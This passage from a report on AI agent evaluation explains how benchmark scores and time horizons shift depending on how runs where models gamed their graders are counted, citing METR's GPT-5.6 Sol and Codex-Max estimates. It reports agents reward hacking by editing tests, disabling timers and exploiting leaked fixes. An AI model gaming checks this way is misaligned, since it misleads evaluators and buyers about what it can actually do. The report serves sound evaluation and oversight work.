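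The evaluator must then judge whether q could be as high as 0.75. The reruns of web-search and coding tasks in the previous section implied values between 15% and 74%, so 0.75 would be high but not absurd. The model's pass rate on similar tasks it attempted honestly also helps in judging q. If it passes only 10% of the long tasks it attempts honestly, there is little reason to think it would have passed 75% of the long tasks it gamed. If it mostly gamed easy tasks, 0.75 could be too low.

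Rerunning the gamed tasks with the loophole closed gives better evidence. If the model passes eight of the 20, the estimate of q is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%, which excludes 75%. If it passes 12, the interval is 36% to 81%, which includes 75% and leaves the question unresolved.

The formula assumes that the model would also have failed honestly wherever its attempt at gaming failed, and this can make a conclusion look safer than it is. Suppose 30 of the 50 failures in the example were failed attempts at gaming, and the model would have succeeded honestly in the same share of those runs as of the gamed passes. The honest outcome is then unknown for 50 runs instead of 20, and q* falls from 0.75 to 0.30.

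A time horizon has no such formula, because the evaluator has to refit the curve for each value of q. In the earlier two-point example, the horizon rises from 9.5 hours at q = 0 to 141 hours at q = 1, passing 20 hours when q is about 0.62.

### Keeping sampling error separate

The next table shows the score and its 95% interval for sampling error at several values of q. It assumes 100 separate tasks with one run each and no failed attempts at gaming.

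| q | Score | 95% interval from sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 26% to 44% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% to 49% |
| 0.75 | 45% | 36% to 54% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

An evaluator who wants to rule out a score of 45% should check the upper limit of the interval, which reaches 45% when q is only about 0.33. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions of honest and gamed passes, the upper limit reaches 45% when q is about 0.61. Adding more tasks raises this value of q, but never above 0.75, the tipping value without sampling error.

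The two kinds of uncertainty can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. If the model passes eight of the 20 gamed tasks when it reruns them, it has 38 honest passes on 100 tasks, a score of 38% with an interval of 28% to 48%. The rerun makes a q of 0.75 unlikely, but the score's interval still includes 45%, because these 100 tasks may be harder for the model than most. The evaluator now needs more tasks, not more information about gaming, which would not be clear from a combined range of 21% to 60%.

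When a benchmark has several runs per task, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, as METR does for time horizons. Using the same random draws for every value of q ensures that the rows differ only in q.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists implicit assumptions and inaccurate measures of uncertainty as separate problems with common ways of reporting benchmarks. An evaluator who reports 30%, with an interval of 21% to 39%, as the model's ability may have calculated the sampling error correctly but has assumed that q is zero.

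### Varying several choices at once

To produce a score, the evaluator chooses a counting rule, sets a threshold for the detector, decides which tasks are faulty and, for a time horizon, picks the shape of the curve. Social scientists handle such choices with multiverse analysis. This method measures how much a result varies across alternative versions of the analysis, which may differ in their exclusion rules or their handling of missing data (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). A specification curve is a chart that orders the results and shows which choices produced each one.

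A sensitivity analysis can include hundreds or thousands of alternative analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of one survey dataset on immigration and welfare. Some found a positive effect and others a negative one, and no single choice fully separated the two groups. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-analysed an earlier study under 960 combinations of choices. One choice was whether to use a large language model or an older kind of machine-learning algorithm as the measuring tool, which is similar to an evaluator's choice of gaming detector.

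A small sensitivity analysis is enough for the 100-run example. Suppose the evaluator is no longer sure that exactly 20 of the 50 passes were gamed. The detector flags 16 passes as gamed at a strict threshold and 24 at a broad one. Ten of the failed runs were on tasks that may be faulty.

| Gamed passes count as | Strict, all tasks | Strict, faulty tasks removed | Broad, all tasks | Broad, faulty tasks removed |
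| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 34% | 38% | 26% | 29% |
| Missing data | 40% | 46% | 34% | 39% |
| Passes | 50% | 56% | 50% | 56% |

The score reaches 45% under the pass rule but not under the failure rule, whichever detector threshold and task set the evaluator uses. If the decision depends on whether the score reaches 45%, the evaluator should therefore spend any remaining effort on estimating q rather than tuning the detector.

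Five of the 12 scores are above 45%, but this does not mean the model has a 42% chance of being above the threshold. The combinations are not equally credible. Deleting gamed runs is hard to defend, for instance, so the middle row deserves less weight than the others. An analyst could also change the proportion by adding more variants of one kind.

METR's four estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max form a small multiverse analysis, combining two counting rules with two sets of tasks. If changing the counting rule and removing faulty tasks had independent effects, doing both would have given an estimate of 4 hours 53 minutes. METR got 5 hours 15 minutes, so testing one change at a time would have slightly understated the highest estimate.

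Most other published checks on AI benchmarks vary something other than the treatment of gaming. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, recalculated its leaderboard with different weights for the grading criteria. GPT-5.4 stayed first every time, and no model moved by more than one place. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) re-scored four benchmarks with a second judge model, and all nine of its main results held across 53 models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built sets of 1,000 questions in four ways and repeated the process 100 times. Changing the mix of questions had more effect than the changes in the other two papers, altering scores and reversing the order of some pairs of models.

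Faulty tasks can affect scores more than gaming does. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The team measured the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five. When they removed the 25 tasks, the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They had first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing the tasks they found was likely to raise scores. But the model judges were not shown whether a run had passed, and people checked each task by hand.

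### Which figure to use for which decision

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from a network of government evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends choosing a statistic that suits the purpose, such as an average for typical performance or a worst case for assessing risk. The same reasoning applies to choosing a rule for counting suspected gaming.

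A safety evaluator often wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold. Underestimating the model is the more serious error here, so the evaluator should compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval around the highest defensible score. The pass-rule score is useful for this because it counts every pass the grader accepted and so doesn't depend on the detector. It is not a strict upper limit, though, because it gives no credit for failed attempts to cheat.

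For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explicitly sought an upper bound on risk. Even the top of the highest interval, 17.4 hours, was below METR's 20-hour danger threshold, so its conclusion did not depend on the counting rule.

The same argument does not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours fall on opposite sides of that line. Sampling error would have been a problem anyway, since the interval for the lower estimate reached 40 hours. METR's decision to rely on other evidence was sensible, because using the 11.3-hour figure would have assumed that Sol could not complete any of the gamed tasks without gaming them.

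Safety evaluators also have to guard against people who want a low score. In early guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities, METR (2024) wrote that researchers should not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. METR was concerned that someone could make a model look safer by declaring its successes "spurious". It recommended altering and rerunning such tasks only if there was a clear bug or if new human attempts showed that the task had become much easier. METR described these guidelines as reasoned guesses. It now counts gamed runs as failures, which lowers scores by design and is a good reason to publish the higher figure as well.

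A buyer risks paying for work that an agent only appears to have done. Suppose that in 100 runs each, product A has 30 honest passes and 20 gamed ones, and product B has 36 honest passes and 2 gamed ones. A leads by 50% to 38% when all passes count, but B leads by 36% to 30% when only honest passes count. Honest passes are the better guide if the buyer's own systems have similar weaknesses, such as tests that an agent can edit.

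If the loophole exists only in the benchmark, A would have to do the buyer's tasks without it and might do well. If q is the same for both products, A overtakes B when q exceeds one third. The buyer would then learn more from a rerun with the loophole closed, or from a trial on its own work, than from either published score.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that success by an unexpected shortcut is still a sign of capability. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the harness or environment. This is a good answer for the buyer, but the objection has more force for the safety evaluator, since a shortcut that crashes a test server may also crash a real one.

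The purpose also affects how to set the detector. Kirgis and colleagues explain that a search for rare, dangerous incidents should mainly avoid missing any, because people can check the false alarms. An estimate of how much a behaviour changes the benchmark score has to account for both missed cases and false alarms. An evaluator with both aims could recompute the benchmark score at more than one threshold, such as the suspicion scores of 0.3 and 0.85 that *Incident-Arena* uses to separate attempts from exploits.

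### What published guidance covers

Official guidance covers parts of this problem. In January 2026, CAISI invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on NIST AI 800-2, a draft written mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to Executive Gov. The NAAIMES document lists exploited loopholes as a common evaluation problem and recommends checking automated transcript scanners against human labels. But it excludes agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results, and the treatment of gamed runs involves both.

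NIST comes closer to recommending a counting rule. It suggests that evaluators may be able to find and discard the affected runs by hand when rule-breaking is rare, and that they might add a judge model to mark those runs as failures automatically when it is common. The two rules give similar scores when gaming is rare. A model with 30 legitimate passes and two gamed passes in 100 runs scores 30.6% if the evaluator discards the gamed runs and 30% if they count as failures. Discarding them would still be a mistake if they were the only runs on an important long task.

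Academic checklists give more guidance on finding invalid passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which requires that success at the task correspond to having the capability, and that a positive grade correspond to success at the task. Looking up a published fix breaks the first condition, and disabling a timer breaks the second.

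Kirgis and colleagues recommend first reporting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the gaming is in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says that the purpose of an analysis should determine whether to exclude affected transcripts, fill in missing values or work with incomplete data. It also suggests reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which could reveal shortcuts that a detector missed.

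Cole and colleagues provide a useful model for reporting borderline cases. They count an exploit only if the agent carried it out and its commands show the purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support that finding but is never required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. Their audit data for *OWE-Bench* lists the 38 runs they counted and 11 borderline cases they did not, so readers who would use a different criterion can redo the audit.

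AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This assurance doesn't show how much the scores would change under another rule for handling suspected cheating.

### A specimen report

The table shows a completed report for the 100-run example, with invented details where the example has none. The last column separates published advice and existing practice from inferences based on the recounts in earlier sections.

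| Item | Specimen entry | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of gaming | The agent exploited the grader or broke a stated rule. Three borderline runs appear in an appendix and do not count. | Practice of Cole and colleagues |
| Rule fixed in advance | Gamed passes are failures. Other rules are sensitivity checks. | NAAIMES recommends preregistration; applying it to the counting rule is an inference |
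| Passes by task length | Under 1 hour: 22 honest and 2 gamed in 40 runs. From 1 to 8 hours: 7 and 8 in 40. Over 8 hours: 1 and 10 in 20. | Inference |
| Detector accuracy | The detector caught 45 of 50 known gamed passes. People read every flagged run and ten unflagged passes. | Advice of Kirgis and colleagues and NAAIMES |
| Score under each rule | Failures: 30% (21% to 39%). Missing data: 37.5% (27% to 48%). Passes: 50% (40% to 60%). | Intervals: advice of NAAIMES. Several rules: practice of METR. |
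| Tipping value | The score reaches 45% at q = 0.75. | Inference |
| Rerun with loophole closed | The model passed 8 of the 20 gamed tasks, for a score of 38% (28% to 48%). | Inference, with Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns as a precedent |
| Dropped tasks | None under the main rule. Treating gamed runs as missing data drops 20 tasks, ten of them over 8 hours. | Practice of METR; the breakdown by length is an inference |
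| Examples and transcripts | The report describes two exploits. Outside reviewers can request transcripts. | Advice of NIST and Kirgis and colleagues |
| Conclusion that survives | The best estimate of honest performance is below 45%, but the test does not rule out 45%. | Practice of METR |

Task length may be the most useful of the inferred items. In the specimen, ten of the model's 11 passes on tasks over eight hours were gamed, so any long time horizon would depend on the one pass that was not. Outside researchers could refit the curve for any q if they had these counts for each task. Without such counts for Sol, nobody outside METR can calculate the q at which its horizon would cross 20 hours.

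The main score also depends on how many gamed passes the detector misses. If it catches 90% of them and found 20, about two more probably remain among the 30 passes counted as honest. The true honest pass rate may then be nearer 28% than 30%.

### Objections to publishing several figures

If a report gives several figures, a developer could quote only the one most favorable to its model. This risk is real, since *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that even AI agents with opposing personas did not choose their analyses at random. But publishing one figure still requires choosing a rule, and makes that choice harder to see. Naming the main rule before testing starts is a better safeguard. NAAIMES describes preregistration as approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator begins work with the model. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose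 a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

No rule written in advance will cover every exploit, as Kirgis and colleagues point out in a different context. If a new exploit doesn't fit the definition, the evaluator can amend it, date the change and report the score under both versions.

Readers who want one number can have it, as long as the evaluator states the scoring rule with it, as in "30%, with gamed passes counted as failures". The evaluator should add the scores under other rules wherever they would change the decision. One score and a sentence about the alternatives would have been enough for Codex-Max, but a single score for Sol would have been misleading under any rule.

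Publishing exploits could also teach models to use them, because transcripts may end up in training data or an agent may find them online during a test. NIST suggests sharing solution files only on request or protecting them from automated scraping. It also suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

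Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check results. NIST notes that public SWE-bench transcripts allowed outsiders to go back and assess how the leaked project history had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators can reduce the risk of disclosure by fixing a loophole before they describe it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* explains that Poolside patched the leaked history in its copies of the benchmarks and submitted the fixes to the official projects. A description of that leak then helps a model little on the patched test, although the general trick may work on other benchmarks.

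### How the press reported the ranges

News coverage of Sol handled the range of estimates fairly well. Transformer said in its headline that the model cheated too much for its testers to measure it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also led with the cheating, while eWeek (2026) led with the counting rule. None of the three put a number of hours in the headline, but all gave both 11.3 and 270 hours in the text and reported that METR considered none of its estimates reliable.

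Press coverage left out some of the detail. Only eWeek reported the 71-hour estimate, and it alone gave a confidence interval, which was for the lowest estimate. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which helps explain why the high estimate is so unreliable. It also wrote that Claude Mythos "still leads", but since Mythos has a horizon of at least 16 hours, that ranking depends on giving Sol's gamed passes little or no credit.

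Transformer compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. The proportions are about right, and the comparison shows why METR distrusted the measurement, but it doesn't convey that the two estimates answer different questions. eWeek came closer by explaining that the evaluation did not show that Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. It advised companies to test agents on their own workflows and ask for documented failure rates.

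An AI-generated news item about GPT-5.4, credited to Smith and a research desk, shows how a range can be misreported. Its web address contained the 13-hour figure, while its text gave 5.7 hours under standard scoring. It wrongly defined a time horizon as how long a model can work on its own before its performance declines. It also said the high score was achieved by gaming, "not by genuine capability", but a recount can't show that the model was unable to do the gamed tasks honestly.

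In its summary of the Sol evaluation, METR stated the counting rule in the same sentence as each estimate. That may be why the three outlets reported the rules along with the numbers.
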